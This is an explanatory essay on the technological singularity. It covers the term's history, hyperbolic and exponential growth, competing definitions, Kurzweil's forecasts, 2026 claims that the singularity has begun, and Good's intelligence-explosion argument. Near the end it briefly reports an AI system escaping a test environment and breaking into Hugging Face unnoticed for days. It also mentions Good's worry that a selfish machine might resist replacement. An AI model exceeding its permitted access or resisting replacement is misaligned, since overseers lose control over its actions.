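# The technological singularity: what the term means, and the intelligence explosion and speed explosion proposed as its causes

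## Where the term comes from and the growth curves behind it

The technological singularity is the hypothesis that machine intelligence could set off progress so rapid that human affairs change beyond recognition. People who take it seriously usually have one or both of two mechanisms in mind. In an intelligence explosion, machines design more intelligent machines, which in turn design even more intelligent ones. In a speed explosion, machines design faster machines and then run on them, so each round of design takes less time than the one before. The term "singularity" was borrowed from mathematics and came into this use through an obituary.

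### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanisław Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and fellow mathematician, about the accelerating progress of technology. That progress appeared to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

Ulam wrote only one sentence on the subject, and it mentions no thinking machines, date or mechanism. It is unclear whether Ulam or von Neumann chose the word "singularity", because Ulam reported only what their conversation "centered on". Later writers have credited von Neumann, and they may be right.

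Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, connected the term with intelligent machines. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* is his opinion article in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, though Vinge later recalled using the term on a panel the year before. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Part of his evidence was that novelists could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war somewhere in between to keep its world intelligible.

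Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) developed the remark into an argument that greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence on a still shorter timescale. The statistician I. J. Good had described this runaway process in 1965. Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces so close that user and machine together count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge read von Neumann as thinking of ordinary technical progress, but he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argued, the world would only get more technical riches than it could absorb. A fast enough run of ordinary inventions would therefore fit Ulam's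 description of a singularity but not Vinge's, however many inventions there were.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to general readers with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil also plotted milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and found that the gaps between them shrank steadily. He treated machine intelligence as the latest stage of this long acceleration, in which people would merge with their technology.

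He also read von Neumann as having observed that progress is exponential. Ulam wrote "ever accelerating", which is a weaker claim because it doesn't specify the shape of the curve. The shape matters because an exponential curve has no singularity.

### What a singularity is in mathematics and in physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving as it does elsewhere, most often because its value grows without limit or is undefined. Kurzweil's example is y = 1/x. The value is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but it is undefined at x = 0 because no number multiplied by zero gives one. "Infinite at zero" is shorthand for a value that grows without limit as x approaches zero and is undefined at zero itself.

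Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained his choice of the word "singularity" by analogy with any place where a function loses some regularity, which does not require anything to become infinite. For example, the V-shaped graph of the absolute value of x has a value of zero at the bottom of the V, but its slope jumps there from −1 to 1 and is undefined at the corner.

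The phrase in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, "essential singularity", is a technical term for a singularity that behaves more erratically than the one in 1/x. The standard example is e^(1/x), which grows without bound as x approaches zero from above and shrinks to zero as x approaches zero from below. Both men knew the technical sense, but "essential" may have been used only for emphasis, and one remembered sentence is weak evidence for a literal reading. Read literally, the phrase would mean that the approach to the point doesn't determine what the curve is approaching.

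Physicists use the word "singularity" for a point where their equations fail. When a massive enough star collapses into a black hole, general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, leads to a point of infinite density at the centre. Most physicists take the infinity as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking's description of a place where "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down".

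Popular writing often confuses the singularity with the event horizon, the surface around it from within which no light can escape. The horizon has a finite size, and gravity there is finite too. The theory breaks down at the singularity, but the known laws still hold at the horizon, and a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would cross it without noticing anything special. Vinge's image of 1983 was the centre of the black hole, but he cared about a property of the horizon, that nobody outside can see past it.

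### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Suppose three quantities each start at 1 and reach 2 after five years. The first grows linearly, by the same amount every year. The second grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. The third grows hyperbolically, with a percentage growth rate that rises in proportion to its size.

| Year (t) | Linear, 1 + t/5 | Exponential, 2^(t/5) | Hyperbolic, 10/(10 − t) |
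|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.98 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | no value |
| 20 | 5 | 16 | −1 |
| 100 | 21 | about 1 million | −0.11 |

An observer who had only the first two rows could not tell the curves apart. By year 9 the hyperbola is far ahead, and at year 10 it is undefined. After year 10 its formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population or a stock of knowledge. The exponential passes a million in year 100 and keeps growing, but it has a finite value at every date.

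Exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in their feedback. If N is the quantity and dN/dt is the speed at which it grows, exponential growth follows dN/dt = gN, where the growth rate g is constant. Hyperbolic growth follows dN/dt = cN², so its growth rate, cN, rises with N. N then goes to infinity in a finite time because 1/N changes at a constant rate, −(dN/dt)/N² = −c, and so falls in a straight line to zero. If N starts at N₀, 1/N reaches zero at t = 1/(cN₀). In the table, c is 0.1 and N₀ is 1, so this happens in year 10.

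The exponential doubles every five years. The hyperbola also takes five years to double at first, but then two and a half, then one and a quarter. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains, so infinitely many fit into ten years. Mathematicians call the date at the end of those ten years a finite-time singularity. Any fixed power of N above 1, not just the square, eventually produces one.

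Growth can also be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at any date. Kurzweil claims to find "double" exponential growth in some technologies, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. The function 2^(2^t) grows this way. Its value at t = 10 has 309 digits, but it is finite at every t.

Kurzweil writes that growth rates will remain finite "from a mathematical perspective" and will only look like a rupture to people with today's minds. He estimates that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential supposedly turns explosive, is more doubtful, because an exponential has no such stage. Its first twenty years have the same shape as any later twenty once the vertical axis is rescaled, and where the bend appears depends on where the graph ends. If the singularity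 is a special date, something other than exponential growth must distinguish it from other dates.

### A population formula that reaches infinity in November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a hyperbolic curve for world population in the journal *Science*. The curve, which was based on population data, reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

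In the usual models of animal populations, crowding slows growth because the animals compete for food, and numbers level off in an S-shape. Von Foerster and his colleagues explained their different curve for humans by proposing that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions against nature, improve its living conditions and so grow at a faster rate. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, a talk summary by Willms, a mathematician at Bishop's University in Quebec, gives the resulting equation. With the best-fitting constants, it is almost exactly the dN/dt = cN² above.

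The three fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, spread over nearly two thousand years, and obtained

N = 179,000,000,000 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The number 2026.87 is the date in November written as a decimal. The typical deviation of the data from the curve was about 7%, which is remarkably small for figures that reach back to the Roman Empire.

The next table compares the formula's mid-year values with actual population. The first three actual figures come from Population Review's *World Population* (2026), which cites United Nations data. The last is a projection for July from the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026).

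| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6.0 billion |
| 2026 | about 480 billion | 8.2 billion |

For three decades, the formula underestimated the world's population. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms notes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. The formula overtook the actual population soon afterwards. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the fit, dates the formula's failure to around 2000. On 15 November 2022, when the United Nations announced that the population had reached eight billion, the formula gave 45 billion.

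The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction much earlier than the population did. Population Review's dates for each successive billion imply average growth of about 1.2% a year from 1927 to 1960 and 2.1% from 1960 to 1974, the kind of rise the mechanism requires. The rate then fell to about 1.7% between 1974 and 1987 and 1.5% between 1987 and 1999, when the formula required 2.2% and 3.0%. The feedback had therefore stopped working by the 1980s, but the population was far enough ahead of the formula by then that it took over a decade to fall behind. Since 1974 the world has added a billion people every eleven to thirteen years, which is closer to a straight line than to either of the other curves.

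DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025), a compilation that draws on United Nations figures, reports that the world population grew by 0.8% over the year to October 2025. The formula gives a growth rate of more than 90% a year for that month.

Population growth probably departed from the model because a larger population no longer led to faster growth, and without that link a model has no reason to produce a hyperbola. Physics of Risk instead blames the model's lack of any limit on resources. That is a fair criticism of the equation, but birth rates can fall without a shortage of food or land. The United Nations (2024) expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and notes that birth rates in some countries have dropped below what demographers anticipated. Von Foerster and his colleagues had themselves called for a deliberate cut in the birth rate to about half its level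 at the time.

The exact date was never very reliable either, because a hyperbola can closely match a long record without narrowly fixing when it reaches infinity. The date had a margin of 5.5 years on each side, so Friday the thirteenth was partly a joke. With the date moved to the late end of that margin and the other constants unchanged, the formula still gives about 31 billion people in mid-2026. Physics of Risk finds that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17 in place of 0.99, also fits reasonably well.

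The formula also fails for the distant past. Run backwards, it puts the first lone human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The authors accepted that a theory about people who communicate loses its meaning that far back. The equation also had to stop describing the human population by November 2026, when it predicts an infinite number of people, because a finite planet cannot hold them. It stopped matching the actual population decades before that date.

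In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recalled the 1960 hyperbola in October 2026, a month before the date on which it had world population becoming infinite. They study an equation of the same family, with software quality in place of population. They report that Chan and colleagues, whose model of automated AI research they build on, also read its "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where the model breaks down. The equation can't be used to predict what happens instead. World population departed from its hyperbola at about six billion, when growth was already slowing. Software quality on such a curve might level off at ten times its present level or at a million times.

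## Whether the singularity is a process or a point in time

People write about the singularity both as an event with a date and as a development that takes years, sometimes in the same text. In his 1993 essay, Vinge called it "a point where our models must be discarded". He also called superhumanity its essence, which would make the singularity the arrival of a certain kind of machine or mind. Some pages later, he said the essence was "the intellectual runaway", which is a process. Vinge had little reason to separate these meanings, because he expected the runaway to be very fast, perhaps a matter of months or days. If it takes years, the singularity could have begun in one sense but not in another.

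### Chalmers's three senses

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes three senses of the word. The loose sense covers any case in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. The moderate sense, which he considers the core one and uses himself, is an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. The strict sense is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

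Ulam's sentence about von Neumann fits the loose sense because it mentions accelerating change but not machines. The industrial revolution would arguably fit too. The moderate sense requires much more, but not a speed explosion or anything infinite. A run of improvements that carried machines far above human intelligence and then stopped would qualify. Chalmers uses "far above" to mean at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

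He also allows decades for the step from human-level machines to machines more intelligent than any human, and decades more for the step to superintelligence, though he thinks years would be a reasonable guess. An intelligence explosion in his sense could therefore last longer than a person's working life.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, classified arguments about the singularity rather than definitions of it. Yudkowsky (2007) complained that most definitions come without premises or a conclusion, and identified three schools of thought that have both. He stated a core claim and a bolder, "strong" claim for each school.

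The accelerating change school, which he associates with Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect the future to bring only as much change as their own past will expect too little. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

Vinge represents the event horizon school, which argues that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. The school's strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do takes a mind at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could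 predict its moves would have to play at its level.

The intelligence explosion school includes Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises rapidly to far above the human level before physical limits stop it.

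Yudkowsky thinks that the core claims support one another but that the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might forecast the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the first smarter-than-human machine. Such a forecast is impossible if the strong event horizon claim is true. If the strong explosion claim is true, it greatly underestimates the pace of progress, because the designers would by then be thinking at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. The explosion and event horizon claims also conflict with each other, although Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out. The claim that intelligence will climb until it meets physical limits is a prediction about the world after smarter-than-human minds exist, which the strong event horizon claim rules out.

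The clearest disagreement is between Kurzweil and Vinge. Vinge argues that prediction fails at the singularity. Kurzweil gives a date for it and predicts that intelligence will then spread from Earth through the universe, which nobody could know if Vinge were right.

The strong event horizon claim is probably the weakest of these, as the chess example shows. A poor player can't name Deep Blue's next move but can predict that it will win. Someone who knows a superior mind's goal can often foresee the result without foreseeing the steps, although a superhuman machine's goal might be unknown too. Vinge himself allowed exceptions to the claim. His 1993 essay discusses human extinction as one possible outcome, and he thought people could make better guesses about the later world by considering what a mind qualitatively superior to ours, not just faster, would be like.

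### Five readings on one timeline

The word "singularity" can refer to a point in time or a process. As a point in time, it can mean the date on which some quantity goes to infinity, the arrival of the first smarter-than-human machine, or the prediction horizon, the date beyond which present forecasting methods fail. As a process, it can mean the runaway loop in which machines improve machines or the whole era of accelerating change.

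In year 0 of an invented timeline, AI systems become able to design and build their successors without people. In year 3, one of those successors surpasses the most able humans at every kind of intellectual work. In year 6, progress levels off because the machines have reached physical limits.

| Reading | Date or span | Has it begun in year 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite value | None | No, and it never will |
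| First superhuman machine | Year 3 | No |
| Prediction horizon | Year 3 if Vinge is right; otherwise it depends on the forecaster | Depends on the forecaster |
| Runaway loop | Year 0 to year 6 | Yes |
| Era of acceleration | From centuries before year 0 until growth stops accelerating, before year 6 | Yes |

Two people in year 1 could agree on every fact about their machines and still disagree about whether they were living in the singularity.

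The first row has no date because nothing on the timeline becomes infinite. A forecaster in year 2 might fit a hyperbola to the record so far and calculate that progress will become infinite in year 5, but progress would have to stop following that curve before then.

Other definitions give different dates. Yudkowsky mentions an old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, which defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. That falls somewhere before year 6, and nobody could be sure it had passed until the slowdown was under way. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, call the singularity the end state, the intelligence explosion the process leading to it, and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems) the mechanism driving that process.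 This clearly distinguishes the three terms, but on the invented timeline nobody would reach the singularity until the explosion was over.

Writers easily slip between treating the singularity as a point in time and treating it as a process. *The Singularity* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, first defines it as the point in time at which people create machines of greater-than-human intelligence. Its central thesis, however, describes a process in which each generation of machines will create a more intelligent one, up to some limit. Kurzweil also mixes the two when he defines the singularity as a "future period" but sets its date as 2045.

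### Whether any of the points has a date

The idea that some quantity becomes infinite at the singularity is the easiest to dismiss, because the people who describe it don't expect it to happen. Chalmers gives a hypothetical case in which speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years, but points out that the laws of physics rule it out, and that even classical physics would if the universe's energy were finite. Yudkowsky's explosion stops at physical limits, and Kurzweil's growth rates stay finite. The date at which a model reaches infinity, as in von Foerster's population formula, is mainly useful as a date by which the model must have failed.

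A prediction horizon depends on who is predicting and when. In 1993 Vinge wrote that an "opaque wall" across the future had moved much closer to the novelists who could no longer extrapolate. This had happened without any superhuman machine. The horizon also differs from person to person. Popular Science gives the example of a time traveller from 1993, who would be awed by powers that the average smartphone user takes for granted. In the same article Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says that AI experts no longer know the state of the art in their own field. If losing track of a technology is enough to cross the horizon, those experts have already crossed it, even though they know more about AI than almost anyone.

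Enhancement would separate observers further. In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) described a hope common among enthusiasts that people who steadily make themselves smarter might navigate the singularity as easily as earlier technological revolutions. He doubted that this route would be safe if it happened abruptly. If the enthusiasts are right, two neighbours could live through the same years and only the unenhanced one would meet a prediction horizon. Such a horizon moves with the observer, like the horizon at sea, whereas distant observers agree on where a black hole's event horizon is.

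Vinge could reply that ordinary forecasters only lack data, but more data would not make people intelligent enough to predict what a superhuman mind will do. This is a good reply, but it ties the horizon to the arrival of the first superhuman machine, so the horizon has a date only if that arrival does.

The singularity may not happen at a single point in time, because abilities arrive unevenly. Good defined his "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because he wrote "all", such a machine arrives only when the last human advantage disappears. Using the first lost advantage instead would give a much earlier date, since machines passed people at arithmetic long before they passed them at chess. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, who argue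 that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They point out that AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. Chalmers recognised the problem in 2010. He assumed a single measure of intelligence as a simplification and promised to examine how the argument might work without it.

The unevenness matters less if the explosion depends mainly on one ability. Good's reasoning uses only one of the many intellectual activities he lists, the design of machines, and a machine that drives poorly could still design its successor. Philosophical Disquisitions takes a similar point from Chalmers, that the explosion requires some capacity that amplifies itself and brings other useful capacities with it, whether or not anyone calls it general intelligence.

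That would replace the superhuman machine with a narrower threshold, the point at which an AI system improves its own successor without a human directing the work. The journalist Harsh Shivam says in *AI singularity explained* that this threshold can be checked, because a system either does this or doesn't. In practice there are degrees. A system may write some of its successor's code under supervision, or nearly all of it, or choose the research questions as well. Zhang and colleagues use a scale that Yampolskiy proposed in 2015, which separates programs that merely alter their own code, programs that get better at tasks within a fixed method, and programs that get better at improving themselves. They conclude that no deployed system has convincingly joined the last group. The scale improves on a yes-or-no test, but "convincingly" leaves room for argument about the cases that will matter.

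Thresholds are still useful for decisions. A country needs a voting age even though nobody's judgement matures overnight. Suppose people on the invented timeline can stop the loop in year 1 but not in year 4. Then there is a last day on which they can stop it, and that day would matter enormously even if no instrument registered it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suspects that people would not notice the moment when the singularity begins. The Week reports that he compares it to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the event horizon and everything seems the same as before. If he is right, a government that waits for proof that the singularity has begun will act too late, so it should choose an earlier trigger that it can observe. Shivam reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers from several AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development,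 in case automated research begins to compound faster than institutions can follow. Because this trigger is the speed of a process, governments could use it without agreeing on when the singularity starts, but someone would still have to set the threshold.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his date for the singularity on a trend. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he proposed the "law of accelerating returns", according to which the rate of change in evolving systems, from living species to computers, tends to increase exponentially. Feedback causes this increase, because each stage of development supplies the tools for the next.

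His model of computing makes the feedback explicit. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. V is proportional to W, since people who know more build better computers. The speed at which W grows is proportional to V, since people use computers to add to their knowledge. Together these give

dW/dt = kW

where k is a constant, and W grows exponentially. Kurzweil then adds spending on computing, N, which attracts more investment as computers improve. The equation becomes dW/dt = kNW. If N rises exponentially, so does the growth rate kN, and the result is double exponential growth, which is still finite at every date.

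Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence of that time to be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005, a change he considered profound enough to call the singularity. Nothing special happens to this curve in that year, and someone else could reasonably have chosen another multiple. If computing power doubled every year, a factor of a million would have put the singularity in 2035.

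Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, objects that "nothing in nature follows a pure exponential". He argues that real growth processes follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that begins like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. The growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has reached. At 1% of the ceiling, it is still growing at 99% of its original rate, and at 10%, it is growing at 90%. Early data therefore contain almost no information about where the ceiling is. Modis estimates that a logistic process at Kurzweil's "knee of the curve" can grow only by another factor of 100.

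Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve. Computers used electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and in his account each new method took over as progress in the previous one slowed. Over a long enough period, the successive S-curves look like a single exponential. The dispute is about whether new methods will keep taking over in this way. Five methods are little evidence for a law, and in some fields no successor appeared. Anyone who extrapolated from the 1969 Moon landing would have expected large lunar bases by now. Kurzweil concedes that computation also has a physical limit, but he calculates that it is trillions of times beyond what his singularity needs.

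The neuroscientist David Linden thinks Kurzweil confuses data with insight, which grows far more slowly. Genome sequencing, for example, has improved exponentially, while the understanding of genetics has advanced slowly. If Linden is right, extra computing power adds less to W than the model assumes, and the feedback is weaker from the start. This is arguably the more damaging criticism, because it applies even before growth nears any ceiling.

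Modis's objection counts against dates that depend on extrapolating smooth growth over decades. It has less force against the intelligence explosion hypothesis, whose supporters already expect growth to level off. They are more concerned with how far above human intelligence that happens. If intelligence rose a hundredfold and then levelled off, Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 would be wrong, but the change would still be one of the largest in history.

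### The published dates

The best-known forecasts are of different things, which makes their record hard to score.

| Forecast | What it dates | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities | Within the twentieth century | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of his four routes | 2005 to 2030 | Open for four more years |
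| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity produced by AI that keeps doubling its own speed | By 2021 | Missed, and withdrawn by him |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Machines that match human intelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" | 2045 | Open |

Good wrote only that his machine was "more probable than not" to appear within the century, so a single miss is weak evidence against his judgement and no evidence against his argument for an intelligence explosion, which contains no date. Yudkowsky, by contrast, derived his date by extrapolating hardware trends, and by 2010 his web page was labelled "obsolete". Chalmers thought hardware was the wrong thing to extrapolate because software was the main obstacle.

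Vinge's forecast has two versions. In the abstract of his essay, he predicts that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence will exist "within thirty years", a period that ended in 2023. In the essay itself, he says he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated those years in his 2010 notes, but applied them to "the Singularity". Vinge expected superhuman intelligence and the singularity to arrive at the same time, so he saw no need to forecast them separately.

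Cautious predictions can also be wrong. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a somewhat more than even chance of arriving before 2100. Sixteen years later, the heads of several AI companies say that human-level AI is here or nearly here.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opens his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) with the claim that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". This borrows the vocabulary of Vinge's school, but Altman goes on to describe the next decade in too much detail to be past a prediction horizon. He forecasts systems that work out novel insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027, and he expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, though he finds the discoveries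 of 2035 hard to imagine.

Altman also calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", as distinct from a system that updates its own code completely autonomously. He says the singularity "happens bit by bit" along one smooth curve, which looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This describes the era of acceleration and is close to Kurzweil's view. Fortune (2026) contrasts Altman's gradual change with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's version, but Kurzweil's curve is smooth too. An exponential curve has the same shape at every date, so Altman's description would have been an equally good reason to announce the singularity in 1925.

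On a podcast published on 25 July 2026, Altman went further and said that "we're now, like, in the singularity", adding "This is the moment", according to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026). Being "in" the singularity suggests a period, but "moment" suggests a point. Elon Musk had been making the same claim since January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". Axios, in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, collected these statements in August and reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential". Taken literally, that phrase describes an exponential curve, which has no singularity.

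Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complains that none of these executives has defined the word. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tries several definitions and finds that each one fails. He is right about most of them, but he omits the one that is easiest to meet, which is that the singularity is the era of accelerating change. Altman and Musk are correct under that definition, but they would have been equally correct in 1958, when Ulam recalled his conversation with von Neumann, so their claim tells nobody anything new. Yampolskiy answered Altman that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity".

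Claims about the singularity are most interesting and most open to dispute when the term means a runaway loop of self-improvement. Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. By that definition it has arguably arrived, because AI systems already help to build their successors. But Axios also reports that the industry has not achieved full recursive self-improvement, since people still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. The loop is therefore incomplete if it must run without people.

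Experts who use self-improvement as the test disagree about whether the singularity has begun. Steven Boykey Sidley, a technology commentator, told TechCentral that he expects Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to design and write its own next version with human oversight "only at the edges", which he counts as the start. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, accepts the test but rejects the claim that the singularity has begun. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that Altman himself believes it. Shivam reports that Russell cites Altman's remark a month earlier that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Someone who expects that in 2028 can hardly think that the self-improvement loop already runs by itself in 2026. Bostrom sees "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thinks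 current systems still cannot keep learning as they work.

Some people point instead to a loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI's systems escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Sidley and Musk both treat such incidents as signs of the singularity. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft of the University of Cambridge blames poor isolation of the test. TechCentral notes that the system was pursuing a benchmark that people had set, and that it didn't choose its own goal or build a successor. It also notes that nobody stopped the system for days because nobody knew. The break-in was a serious safety failure, but it would be evidence for a runaway loop only if the system had also been improving itself.

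On November 22, Musk declared that superintelligence had unmistakably arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He was using the term to mean the arrival of superhuman machines. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about the distribution of prime numbers, which he said he had found together with Claude. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice.

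LeCun's example refutes Musk by Good's definition, if driving counts as an intellectual activity. Vinge's definition is easier to meet, because his four routes include a person and a computer working as one. A mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude might be a candidate, at least in mathematics. The proof was still unverified when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covered the announcement later that month.

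The same article reports a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity is approaching a point beyond which it could lose control. Wang describes a process that is already under way and includes a threshold still ahead. He wants the industry to change course before humanity crosses it. People can accept his warning without agreeing on whether the singularity has begun.

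## Why machines that design better machines might cause an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good argued that there would be an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

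He also wrote that this machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the full sentence, but Chalmers's quotation stops just before the condition. The condition has no bearing on whether an explosion happens, since a machine that didn't tell people how to control it could still design its successor. People would then need at least one more invention, a way to control it. Vinge, in *Technological Singularity*, quotes the condition but thinks Good avoided the most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

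Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that designs one better machine has not caused an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good assumed the process can repeat. The paper uses "recursive self-improvement" for every loop of this kind, including those that only multiply the speed of progress and those whose gains quickly fizzle out. Good doesn't explain in his three sentences why the loop would lead to an explosion instead of fizzling out.

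Good had gone into more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for slightly more money. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, by which he meant one far faster than any before it. This definition does not require infinite growth. He guessed that the explosion would happen in 1978.

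The 1962 paper also raises two difficulties that recur in the later debate. The first is that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, so Good suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. The second is that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Good considered it "odds on" that there was none but offered little evidence.

### Chalmers's three premises

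Chalmers restated Good's argument in 2010 so that anyone who rejects the conclusion would have to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
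3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He adds "absent defeaters" to every line, where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He measures intelligence only by behaviour, so critics who doubt that a machine could be conscious or truly understand anything can still accept the argument.

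The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion is too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers pointed out that IQ gains are too slow to do this within the argument's time limits. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, so three centuries would add 90 points, which might bring people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

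Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with an argument about brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, because its parts interact according to physical laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He concludes that the emulation will behave like a human, which makes it AI by his definition.

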